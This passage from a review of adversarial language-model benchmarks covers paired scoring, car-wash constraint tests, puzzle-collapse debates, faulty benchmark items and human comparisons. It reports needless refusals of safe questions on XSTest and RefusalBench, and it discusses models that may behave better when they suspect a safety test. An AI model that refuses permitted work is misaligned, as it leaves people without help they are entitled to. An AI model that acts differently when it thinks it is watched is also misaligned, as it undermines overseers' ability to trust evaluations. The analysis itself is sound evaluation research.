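so a positive number favours walking. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, once for a car wash and once for a coffee shop. For the car wash, a model that relied on the constraint would give about the same score at every distance, always below zero, because the car has to be there however short the trip is. For coffee, its score should start above zero and fall as the distance grows.

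All seven models' scores fell as the distance grew on both errands, and the curves for coffee and the car wash had much the same shape, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97. The constraint only shifted the curve towards driving. At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B scored 8.4 for coffee and 4.9 for the car wash, and 4.9 still means odds of about 130 to 1 in favour of walking. It began to prefer driving at 5 kilometres for coffee and at 2 kilometres for the car wash.

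GPT-OSS-120B was the only one of the seven models to prefer "drive" on any of the six phrasings of the car-wash question, and it did so on all six. But the constraint moved its score by an average of 2.5, less than Qwen3-32B's 2.9. It got the question right mainly because its scores favoured walking less even without the constraint. At 10 metres, its score was only 0.9 for coffee, so a modest shift brought it down to −2.1 for the car wash. The two models respond to the constraint about equally, although a count of right answers would suggest that only GPT-OSS-120B responds to it.

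The models answered without writing any reasoning first, so these results may not hold when a model reasons before answering.

The team repeated the experiment with a petrol station and a tyre shop and found similar curves. The answer key for the tyre question is doubtful, because it lists "drive" as correct even though the driver has a flat tyre. In its larger benchmark, the team counts driving on a flat tyre as a mistake.

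An earlier version of the paper led with the claim that distance influenced the models 8.7 to 38 times as much as the goal. Those figures match the results for the most drastic edits, which moved the car wash 100 kilometres away or changed the goal to buying coffee. With vaguer replacements, such as "not far from my home", the ratio ranges from 0.5 to about 19. Li and colleagues now treat the ratio only as a rough ranking.

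### Errors concentrate on objects that must be present

The team wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB) to test whether the problem went beyond car washes. In 142 of its 500 prompts, a tempting cue (something is close, quick, cheap or has a fitting name) conflicts with one of five kinds of unstated constraint. Another 141 are rewrites of these prompts without the constraint. Most of the others vary how strong the cue is or how explicitly the prompt states the constraint. Fourteen models answered every prompt ten times, and another model graded the answers. The table gives average accuracy on the 142 prompts where the constraint applies.

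| Constraint | Example | Right answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car must be at the car wash | 61.5 |
| Procedure | The shop has already closed | 81.7 |
| Scope | A petrol station doesn't repair tyres | 83.9 |
| Capability | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0 |
| Validity | The car has a flat tyre | 93.3 |

Presence was the hardest kind for 12 of the 14 models, with scores from 29.4% for Llama 4 Scout to 91.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models noticed most unstated requirements, so the viral question is a poor guide to how they handle them in general. Accuracy also fell as the cue got stronger. On 19 scenarios that came in three versions, it was 84.3% with a weak cue, 76.1% with a medium one and 70.0% with a strong one, which fits the results for distance.

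Models did worse on the rewrites without the constraint (73.9%, against 84.2% with it). This could mean that many of their right answers came from habit, but HOB is a poor test of that because a model may be reacting to other differences between the two versions of a prompt. One prompt asks how to get to a car wash five minutes away to have the car washed before a road trip. In its rewrite, the person is going there to pick up a gift card for a friend's birthday. The two versions also differ in length by ten words on average. The marking was less reliable on the rewrites too. Two people who re-marked a sample agreed with the marking model on 75% and 87% of the rewrites, but on 89% to 97% of the other prompts. Li and colleagues therefore use HOB only to show how widespread the errors are.

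### One hundred validated pairs

CORE-100 is a stricter set built to measure habit properly. Each question has two versions that differ in one fact and by at most two words in length. For instance, changing "drop off my car" to "pick up my car" in a question about a nearby garage would reverse the answer.

Five people answered each version, and the team kept a pair only if at least four of the five agreed on each version and the preferred action switched between the two. Two auditors then had to agree that only the decisive fact had changed. The team discarded 41 of the 141 candidate pairs, including one that wrongly assumed household bleach can't chlorinate a swimming pool. In July 2026 ten models answered every version seven times, choosing between two actions each time.

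Li and colleagues call the action that the constraint requires, such as driving, the constraint-heavy action. Two rates describe a model:

- p_A is how often it chooses that action when the constraint is active.
- p_R is how often it chooses the same action when the constraint has been removed.

*Selectivity* is the difference, S = p_A − p_R. A model with a fixed habit has equal rates and a selectivity of zero, whether it always drives, always walks or tosses a coin. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on the two halves of the test. Since the model is right with probability p_A on one half and 1 − p_R on the other,

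balanced accuracy = (p_A + 1 − p_R) / 2 = (1 + S) / 2

An ordinary adversarial test reports only p_A. It differs from balanced accuracy by

p_A − (1 + p_A − p_R) / 2 = (p_A + p_R − 1) / 2

This is half the difference between p_R, the rate of applying a constraint that isn't there, and 1 − p_A, the rate of missing one that is. Ordinary scoring therefore gives too high a score to any model that applies absent constraints more often than it misses real ones.

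Claude Opus 4.6 had p_A = 1.00 and p_R = 0.18, for a selectivity of 0.82 and a balanced accuracy of 91%, so ordinary scoring overstates its performance by nine points. GPT-5.4 had p_A = 0.92 and p_R = 0.31, for a selectivity of 0.61 and an overstatement of 11 points. The human raters had p_A = 0.97 and p_R = 0.10, for a balanced accuracy of about 93%. Opus scores higher than the raters on the adversarial half alone but slightly lower on both halves combined.

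The comparison favours the raters because their answers also determined which pairs stayed in the set. At least four of five raters had to agree on each version, so their accuracy couldn't fall below 80% on either half. A fair comparison would need people whose answers weren't used to select the pairs.

### The paired ranking

The table lists the ten models by selectivity. The first three columns of figures are percentages, and the last gives each model's rank on the adversarial half alone.

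| Model | p_A | p_R | Selectivity | Rank on p_A alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3 | 11.7 | 87.6 | 2= |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4 | 12.1 | 84.3 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3 | 16.7 | 82.6 | 2= |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0 | 18.4 | 81.6 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 98.7 | 19.2 | 79.5 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.0 | 22.6 | 71.4 | 6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.1 | 24.9 | 65.2 | 8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.4 | 23.7 | 63.7 | 9 |
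| GPT-5.4 | 91.6 | 30.6 | 61.0 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4 | 39.4 | 41.0 | 10 |

Ordinary scoring overstates the performance of all ten models by 4 to 11 points, and the amount varies enough to change their ranking. When a model must get both versions of a pair right, Opus falls from first to fourth and DeepSeek R1 rises from fifth to second. The order at the top is uncertain. Going by each model's most common answer, DeepSeek V4 Pro got both versions right in 88 pairs and Opus in 81, and their order could easily change with another 100 pairs. The gap between these models and GPT-5.4, which got both versions right in 63 pairs, is much larger.

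Models applied absent constraints at similar rates for all five kinds of constraint (19% to 28%), but they missed active ones mainly when an object had to be present. The average p_A was 73% for these presence constraints and at least 92% for every other kind. GPT-5.4 chose the right action in 47% of its answers on presence constraints and in all its answers on the other four kinds. Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro never missed a presence constraint. Only 16 of the 100 pairs are about presence, so the figures for single models are rough.

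### Prompts that seemed to help

A tester who uses only adversarial items can also misjudge a remedy. A prompt that pushed a model towards driving on every errand would raise its score on car-wash questions, but the results would not show its mistakes on errands where driving is the wrong answer. Jo, for example, tested prompts on the car-wash question itself, where more "drive" answers always count as progress.

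Li and colleagues tried three prompts on four models, using both halves of CORE-100. They asked the models to think step by step, to list the conditions that the goal depends on, or to break the goal into steps or resources. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and model improved selectivity by more than chance could explain after a correction for the number of tests. In that case, breaking down the goal raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity by four points. Selectivity fell in six of the 12 combinations.

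Listing conditions raised GPT-5.4's p_R by about five points but left its p_A almost unchanged. The model was still missing about half of the presence constraints, and fixing those would have added eight points, so the researchers' explanation that it didn't improve because it was already near the maximum isn't quite right.

A fourth prompt asked the model to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable. It left DeepSeek R1's p_A about the same but raised its p_R by 31 points, a harm that testing on the adversarial half alone would have missed.

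On HOB, the same instruction to list conditions raised Llama 4 Scout's score over all 500 prompts from 51.2% to 57.8%, where a prompt counts as correct only if all ten answers are right. Li and colleagues call this misleading because the whole gain came from prompts without an active constraint, while accuracy on prompts with one fell from 66.9% to 57.0%. By the paired standard, the result is still an improvement, since the average of the two groups' accuracies rose from about 48% to 58%. GPT-5.4 improved on both groups, by 11 and 12 points.

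Paired scoring can't be the only reason the gains disappeared on CORE-100. HOB requires ten right answers out of ten, which rewards a prompt that makes answers steadier, and its models answered in their own words instead of choosing between two options. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say which difference was responsible.

Stating the constraint outright helped more. Adding a clause that stated it raised accuracy by 16 points for Llama 4 Scout and 12 points for GPT-OSS-120B, compared with adding a similar clause that didn't. Models that already rarely missed constraints gained little.

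Model graders can make the same mistakes as the models they mark. The researchers had GPT-5.4 mark 480 answers whose correctness they already knew. It made no mistakes when it saw only the question, the right answer and the response. When it was also told which constraint the pair was about, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the constraint-free versions as wrong. A study that named the constraint in its marking instructions for both halves of each pair would therefore report strong caution even in models that had none.

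### Limits of the pairs

In CORE-100, a model has to pick one of two actions. In a normal conversation, it could ask where the car is or say that the answer depends on the car's location. The test can't measure how often models would do either.

Claude drafted the questions, but this gave no obvious advantage to the two Claude models tested, which came fourth and sixth. The raters found the versions without the constraint less natural, scoring them 3.3 to 3.6 out of 5 across the three rounds of checking, compared with 4.0 to 4.2 for the versions with it. Odd wording may lead a model to treat a question as a trick question, which could explain some of the errors counted as over-caution.

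Selectivity also gives the two errors equal weight, though their consequences differ. Someone who walks to the car wash can't wash the car, while someone who drives there for a gift card only wastes a little fuel. A user might reasonably prefer a model that errs towards driving, so the separate rates are worth reporting alongside the combined score.

Pairs partly correct for memorisation, because a model that had only learned to say "drive" to questions like the viral one would have a higher p_A but a lower p_R.

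### Needless refusals

Models trained to refuse dangerous requests can learn to refuse anything that contains a dangerous-sounding word. For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe questions, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program), that resemble unsafe ones. A model that answered everything would get a perfect score on these, so they also made 200 unsafe versions with small edits, such as "kill a person". The table gives the percentage of safe and unsafe questions that each model refused outright. The last column applies the idea of selectivity to their figures by giving the difference between the two percentages.

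| Model | Safe questions | Unsafe questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original instructions | 38.0 | 99.5 | 61.5 |
| Llama 2, no instructions | 14.0 | 97.5 | 83.5 |
| Mistral 7B, no instructions | 0.8 | 23.5 | 22.7 |
| Mistral 7B, safety instructions | 9.6 | 87.5 | 77.9 |
| GPT-4 | 6.4 | 97.5 | 91.1 |

Mistral 7B without instructions looks best on the safe half, and Llama 2 with its original instructions looks best on the unsafe half, but both are poor at telling safe items from unsafe ones. GPT-4 isn't first on either half, but its responses differ most between the two.

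Röttger and colleagues think the needless refusals come from a shortcut, in which a word like "kill" triggers a refusal regardless of context. With its original instructions, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of 25 questions that named a safe setting, including one about killing someone in the video game Call of Duty. Safety instructions made both models refuse more unsafe questions, but also more safe ones. As with the car wash, the two errors aren't equally serious, and Röttger and colleagues say it can be reasonable to accept some needless refusals if the model becomes much safer.

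Recent models do well on the test. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists scores of 0.95 to 0.99 out of 1 for six of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Stanford AIMS Lab classes the test as saturated on its *XSTest* page. Röttger and colleagues warned that a good result doesn't show that a model is well calibrated in general, since the questions are short, simple and all in English.

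Current models still differ in how well they separate dangerous specialised requests from harmless ones. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three protein-design requests. Each set keeps the task the same but varies the target, from an ordinary human protein to a toxin or a protein from a dangerous pathogen. The paper subtracts the refusal rate on the harmless requests from the rate on the riskiest ones, which is the same measure as selectivity. Among 19 models, Grok 4.20 had the highest difference, 0.787, but ranked only seventh by overall refusal rate. Kimi K2.6 refused about 95% of all the requests, so its difference can't be much above 0.15.

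Weidener and colleagues work for a company that builds AI tools for biology, which gives them a reason to dislike refusals. Their risk labels also don't determine which requests a model should refuse. Someone designing a protein that binds to a toxin may be working on a treatment, so a large difference in refusal rates between risk levels shows that a model responds to risk, but not that its refusals are right.

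## Impossible, very long and unrealistic items

Several of the studies above included a few questions with doubtful answers, but a widely discussed study from 2025 had more serious problems. Some of its puzzles had no solution, and others had solutions too long for the models to write out. Failing such a puzzle isn't evidence that a model can't reason. But most of the puzzles were sound, and the models failed many of those too.

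### Four puzzles of growing size

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles whose size they could increase without changing the rules:

- **Tower of Hanoi.** The solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a stopover. Only one disk may move at a time, and a disk may never rest on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
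- **Checker Jumping.** Red and blue checkers stand in a row with one gap between the colours, and have to swap sides by sliding and jumping. With *n* of each colour this takes at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing.** Actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World.** The solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

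Researchers at Apple ran each model 25 times on each size of puzzle. A program checked the moves, and a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong. On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. On medium puzzles, reasoning models did better, and on large ones both kinds scored about zero.

The reasoning models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, but then less as the puzzles neared the size at which accuracy collapsed, even though the models had room for more. When the researchers put the solution method for two of the puzzles in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out, accuracy still collapsed at about the same size. They concluded that the models don't develop a general ability to reason that holds beyond a certain level of complexity.

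### Crossings with no solution

The boat in the larger River Crossing puzzles held three people. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that at most five pairs can cross in such a boat, but the study included puzzles with six or more. The prompt asked for a list of moves, so a model that correctly called the puzzle impossible would have scored zero. Lawsen writes that models lost marks this way, but quotes no example.

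Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. Malek and colleagues note that the reply began as a joke, but they accept some of its objections. The objection about the boat is correct, and Shojaee and colleagues removed the crossings with six or more pairs from a revised version of their paper. They answered that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and that the three-pair puzzle can be solved in only 11 moves.

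That puzzle is small, with three pairs and a boat giving 2⁷, or 128, arrangements by the formula in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), many of which break the rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually went wrong after about four moves, yet it solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles because these are rare on the web.

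Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the test with only solvable crossings, running each puzzle ten times on one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two, so not all reasoning models of that year shared the early failure. It also reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four.

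The 100-pair puzzle is much easier than it sounds. Two pairs can cross, one pair can bring the boat back, and the rest can follow in the same way. Every actor stays with their own agent throughout, so no rule is broken. After 98 round trips, the last two pairs cross, for a total of 197 crossings. Gemini did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, a puzzle that needs far fewer crossings but has very few solutions. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and a graph of accuracy against size can be misleading even when every puzzle has a solution.

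### Answers too long to write out

Lawsen's other main objection is that some of the puzzles need answers longer than most of the models were allowed to write. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi takes about ten tokens to write. Twelve disks need 4,095 moves, or about 41,000 tokens, which fits within the 64,000-token limit the researchers set for most models. Thirteen disks need about 82,000 tokens, which exceeds it. The original study went well beyond 13 disks, and the revised version stops at 12.

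But the models began to fail at seven or eight disks. Eight disks take 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, so the token limit can't have been the cause. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit, and suggests that the models cut their answers short.

Chan (2025), in *Beware General Claims about “Generalizable Reasoning Capabilities”*, reran part of the study and found some support for this. With nine disks or more, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task would take too many tokens, described the correct method, and then gave a wrong list of moves without working it out. This probably explains why the models wrote less reasoning on large puzzles. It does less to excuse the wrong answers, because a model can decline to write a list it has described as too long.

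It also doesn't explain the errors on smaller puzzles. According to Shojaee and colleagues, the first wrong move with eight disks typically came at about move 40, well before the answer became long.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the length explanation by asking Gemini for only a few moves at a time, each time from the position it had reached. It still failed consistently from about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they had trouble from four disks, mostly because they moved disks back and forth without breaking any rule. The need to write one long answer therefore doesn't explain the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi, at least for this model. But splitting the answer into parts doesn't reduce the number of moves that all have to be right.

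Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy from a small number of trials. Shojaee and colleagues say in their reply that the program is a textbook exercise, so the models may have memorized it. The result shows that the models could produce the method, but not whether they could follow it for hundreds of moves.

### Longer versions of easy tasks

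The tasks that Malek and colleagues generated with a program avoid most of these problems, because each has an answer and the answer is short. In the counting task, a model counts how often certain words occur in a passage. In the logic task, it decides which of four sets of true and false values makes a formula true, and the formula can be nested up to 12 levels deep. In the travel task, it plans a trip through a given number of cities within a budget. Malek and colleagues describe the tasks as easy for people but tedious.

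The table gives scores in percent for a small and a large version of each. Each score comes from about 20 problems. In the counting and travel tasks, a model had five tries at each problem and needed to be right only once.

| Task | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count one word in a short passage | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| Count six words in a longer passage | 95 | 35 | 30 |
| Logic formula of depth 4 | 100 | 100 | 75 |
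| Logic formula of depth 12 | 35 | 35 | 17 |
| Visit 5 of 10 cities | 100 | 90 | 34 |
| Visit 8 of 20 cities | 75 | 5 | 0 |

Guessing would score 25% on the logic task, so even o1 did little better than chance on the deepest formulas. Its counting scores in this table are high, but its accuracy fell below 40% when it had to count three or more words in much longer passages.

A fourth task used stories in which people give, eat and swap apples, and the model had to calculate how many someone had at the end. Adding irrelevant people and sentences lowered the scores. DeepSeek-R1 solved 75% of the problems with one extra person and no extra sentences, but 35% with six extra people and 60 extra sentences.

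Malek and colleagues attribute the failures to several causes, including small errors adding up, models losing track of the situation, and models guessing instead of calculating. On long logic formulas, for instance, models looked for quick ways to rule out options. A low score on a long task doesn't by itself show which of these causes led to it.

Some of the scores may also reflect a fault in the test. In a related task, DeepSeek-R1 had to pick the negation of a formula from four options. It scored 15% on the shallowest formulas, below the 25% expected from guessing, and between 68% and 82% on the deepest. A model that can negate the deepest formulas should also be able to negate the shallowest, so the low score seems more likely to come from the format or marking of its answers than from its logic.

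### How small errors add up

If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and one mistake makes the final answer wrong, its chance of finishing *n* steps correctly is pⁿ. With 99.9% accuracy per step, the chance of getting 1,000 steps right is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

| Accuracy per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | about 0 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
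| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

On long tasks, a very small change in accuracy per step can look like a collapse or a breakthrough. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the number of steps it can finish half the time is ln(0.5)/ln(p), which is 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that tests made of short questions understate progress, since a model that improves from 99% to 99.9% gains less than a point on such a test but can handle tasks ten times as long.

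The formula assumes that the error rate stays constant and that the model never corrects itself. The Tower of Hanoi results don't fit these assumptions. If we take Claude 3.7 Sonnet's near-perfect score with five disks to be 95%, its accuracy per move would be about 99.8%, and it should get all 255 moves for eight disks right about 66% of the time. Almost none of its solutions for eight or more disks were correct, so its error rate per move must have been higher on the larger puzzles.

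Sinha and colleagues found one way this can happen. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, and then named one word per turn. The model had to add that word's number to a running total. The task takes no planning, because the researchers supply every step. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 fewer than half of the runs were still correct for even the best model, Qwen3-32B.

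The models' accuracy on single turns also fell as a run went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced a model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes these contained, the worse the model did at turn 100. It seems to have continued the pattern of errors in its earlier answers. The same happened with larger models.

Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on kept the same accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong. So this effect may not explain why the reasoning models failed on the Tower of Hanoi, although in that test the earlier mistakes were in the same answer, not in previous turns.

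Reasoning also greatly increased how many additions a model could do in one go. GPT-5 managed 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the errors were evenly spread, GPT-5 made about one mistake in 10,000 steps and Gemini about one in 540.

### Reasoning or reliability

Sinha and colleagues conclude that models fail at long, simple tasks because they fail to carry out a plan, and that researchers have mistaken this for a failure to reason. Shojaee and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from similar evidence. The models they tested failed even when the prompt included the method, and the researchers took this as a sign of limits in following logical steps. The two groups disagree partly about whether "reasoning" includes carrying out a known method without mistakes. But their views also suggest different remedies. If the problem is reliability,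 a model should succeed once something catches its occasional errors.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a reasoning mode, to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. In each call, the model had to give a single move and the resulting position, and the prompt contained the method, the current position and the previous move. A program discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, and repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. The system made every move correctly.

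Voting helps so much because errors rarely coincide. If the correct move has probability *p* and competes with one wrong move, the chance that the correct one gets *k* votes ahead first is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p = 99.9% and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion steps. Over a million steps, the chance of any error is about 0.1%. Without voting, the chance of a perfect run would be practically zero. The calculation assumes errors are independent, which was only roughly true. One step needed 18 rounds of voting.

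The error rate for single moves also hardly changed as the researchers added disks. This is good evidence that the moves in a large puzzle aren't harder than those in a small one, and that the difficulty comes from producing hundreds of them in a row. But the researchers had divided up the task in advance, so in each call the model only had to make one move and work out the new position, which a program passed to the next call. The experiment shows that the model could do each step when asked, but not whether it could have organised the work itself.

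Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, left more of this work to the model. They had GPT-OSS-120B compute MD5, a standard procedure that turns a text into a 32-character code. Programs did the arithmetic, but the model had to make 196 calls to them in the right order and copy four large numbers from each call to the next. Of the 34 runs that produced a code, 21 produced the correct one. Another 71 runs with the same provider produced no code, though some of these were development runs that the researchers had stopped early.

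The same model, given the same instructions, succeeded far less often when its earlier reasoning was missing from its input. Some companies that host the model return an error when a request includes this reasoning. A tester who uses one of these companies has to leave it out, and could easily mistake the company's restriction for a limit of the model's ability.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost never solved the river-crossing puzzle with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. A model that got each move right only 90% of the time would still solve it about 31% of the time, so Claude probably couldn't find the plan, rather than just making occasional mistakes in carrying it out. A test that varied the plan's length and the difficulty of finding it separately would distinguish these causes more clearly than one that increases both at once.

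### Questions with wrong answers

Faulty test questions are common, and a puzzle without a solution is an extreme case. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked questions from fifteen popular benchmarks on which models already did well. They gave each question to several models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answers in the key and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. They call the cleaned sets "platinum" benchmarks.

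One question from GSM8K begins with ten stalls of cows and later mentions "each of the twenty stalls". In another, from a simpler maths set called SVAMP, you have 14 bags of cookies and must work out how many bags you have, and the answer key lists two.

The table shows five of the fifteen benchmarks. The last two columns give the average number of errors per model before and after the cleaning.

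| Benchmark | Questions checked | Faulty | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | 300 | 30 | 18.8 | 4.3 |
| GSM8K | 300 | 27 | 10.1 | 5.2 |
| SQuAD2.0 (questions about a passage) | 250 | 90 | 56.2 | 9.9 |
| MMLU high-school maths | 270 | 2 | 20.5 | 19.5 |
| Winograd schemas | 200 | 5 | 16.6 | 15.0 |

(The text of the paper says that 5% of the GSM8K questions have errors, but 27 out of 300 is 9%.)

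Faulty questions matter most when scores are high. They make up only 9% of the GSM8K sample but account for about half of the models' errors. An adversarial set built from those errors would therefore contain about 50% faulty questions.

The errors that remain after cleaning are real. In one Winograd question, stirring coffee with a pen was a bad idea "because it got full of ink", and most models said that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated that a school trip needed 4,422 ÷ 6 = 737 buses, then rounded up to 738 because there can't be a fraction of a bus. On similar problems, it made this mistake 20% of the time when the answer was a prime number. These models date from January 2025 or earlier, so the examples show what cleaning can reveal but not how current models perform.

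The method is biased in the models' favour. The researchers looked only at questions that some model had failed, so an ambiguous question stayed in the set if every model gave the expected answer. Some of the sets are also small. A model with no errors on 100 questions could still have a true error rate of 3%, since a model with that rate would get all 100 right about one time in 20.

### The case for artificial items

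A sound question may still be one that nobody would ask. Few people need a list of 1,023 moves for the Tower of Hanoi or answers to the puzzles Malek and colleagues wrote, which have the difficulty removed. Raters also found some of the questions in CORE-100 unnatural.

Researchers use such items because they can change one thing at a time. In the running-total task, Sinha and colleagues supplied both the facts and the plan, so any failure had to come from carrying out the plan. In an ordinary office task, a failure could also come from missing facts or a bad plan. A program can generate new items if the old ones leak into training data, and it can check every step.

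A finding from an artificial test may hold in more realistic ones. Sinha and colleagues report that earlier mistakes also led to further mistakes when models shopped on a simulated website or did chores in a simulated house. They still describe success on their own task as necessary but not sufficient for doing long tasks in the real world.

Chan objects to drawing general claims from artificial tasks. Chan would almost certainly make mistakes writing out 1,023 moves by hand, and would write a program instead, as the models can. In Chan's view, how well a model's habits work on the problems people bring to it matters more than whether it can imitate a computer. Chan argues that critics who see a fundamental limit should show it across many tasks and explain why it hasn't stopped models from writing useful software.

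This is a good objection to the broad conclusion of *The Illusion of Thinking*, whose revised version calls the puzzles a "narrow slice" of reasoning tasks. It is less convincing where exactness matters and no program is available. Meyerson and colleagues point out that some safety-critical systems can't tolerate any errors, and a model that works through thousands of records has to be consistent even if each record is easy.

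### How often the hard cases come up

Vendrow and colleagues left adversarial examples out of their tests because such examples generally don't resemble the rare cases that come up when a model is used. The important exception is when users are trying to make the model fail.

Suppose that 1% of the requests a model receives are trick questions, which it fails 60% of the time, and that it fails 2% of the rest. Its overall failure rate is

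0.01 × 0.60 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0258, or 2.58%

Someone who saw only the adversarial score would expect the model to fail more than 20 times as often as it does. Halving the failure rate on trick questions would lower the overall failure rate to 2.28%, while halving the rate on ordinary requests would lower it to 1.59%. Most users would therefore benefit more from improvements on ordinary requests.

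If an opponent picks every request, the failure rate is 60%. An opponent who can try three different trick questions will see at least one failure about 94% of the time if the failures are independent. The ordinary score is almost useless in this case. A company that runs a public chatbot has both ordinary users and opponents, so it needs both the ordinary score and the failure rate on trick questions.

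The amount of harm each failure does also matters. If a failure on a trick question did ten times as much damage as one on an ordinary question, trick questions would cause about 75% of the harm in the first example, although they cause 23% of the failures. Calculating these shares requires, besides test scores, an estimate of how often each kind of request occurs, which a set of adversarial items can't supply.

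### Scenarios that look like tests

An unrealistic item may also change how a model behaves. People read a question differently when they suspect a trick, and a model may do the same. This is a concern especially in tests that use an invented situation to see whether a model would do something harmful. A model that takes the situation for a test might behave better than it would in use, and its good score would then be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

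*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes work at the AI Security Institute, a British government body. One of the two reasons it gives for why a model might suspect a test is that the surroundings, such as replies from a simulated user or results from a simulated tool, don't look real. To study this, the institute collected records of its own staff using Claude Code, a programming assistant, so that it could compare invented scenarios with real work.

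The other reason is the task itself, since many of the dangers the institute tests for arise only in high-stakes work that models probably don't do yet. A model that knows roughly where it is used could reasonably suspect a test however realistic the surroundings are, and the institute says this may be unavoidable.

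## The same items given to people

Many adversarial tests are based on the assumption that people find their items easy. If people fail an item too, a model's failure may show only that the item is hard. People also get some simple questions wrong, and psychologists seldom conclude from these errors that people lack the ability being tested.

### Questions that catch people out

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length end in small fins. The line whose fins fold back over it, like arrowheads, looks shorter than the line whose fins spread outwards. It still looks shorter after you measure both, but nobody takes the illusion as evidence that people can't see.

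Most people answer the original Linda problem incorrectly, judging that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) points out that researchers conclude from this that people rely on a different rule of thumb in that situation, not that they can't judge how likely two things are to be true together.

In the best-known question on the cognitive reflection test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The answer is five cents. Most adults can do the arithmetic, but many say ten cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) reports that on one version of the test, 41.1% of people's answers were the tempting wrong one and 22.8% were wrong in some other way.

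In the same paper, models took the test while role-playing as different people. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got every question right. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the tempting answer 25.5% of the time, though some of those mistakes may have been part of the role.

The Moses illusion is the closest human parallel to the altered puzzles. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know the story is about Noah. They miss the change and answer the familiar question, like the models that gave the solution to the original chameleon puzzle.

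Psychologists can excuse these mistakes because they have other evidence that people have the ability. People who get the Linda problem wrong answer many other probability questions correctly, and many accept the right answer once someone explains it. Researchers would need similar evidence about a model to excuse its mistakes in the same way.

### Firestone's conditions for a fair comparison

Firestone (2020) argued in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers should separate competence from performance in machines as they do in infants and animals. Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. When they watch a puppet show, they stare longer at an object that floats, which suggests that they expected it to fall.

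The distinction can also confirm a difference in ability. Chimpanzees don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. To test this, researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, so the vocal tract wasn't the only obstacle.

Firestone took three conditions for a fair comparison from research on programs that recognise images:

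1. **Give the machine people's limits.** Tiny changes to a picture can make a program call a cat a dog, while people notice nothing. But people see the picture through imperfect eyes. When researchers made changes that still fooled programs behind a simulated retina, the altered cat also looked like a dog to people who saw it briefly.
2. **Give people the machine's limits.** Some programs label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", but they have to choose from a fixed list of labels. When people had to choose from the same labels, they agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict.
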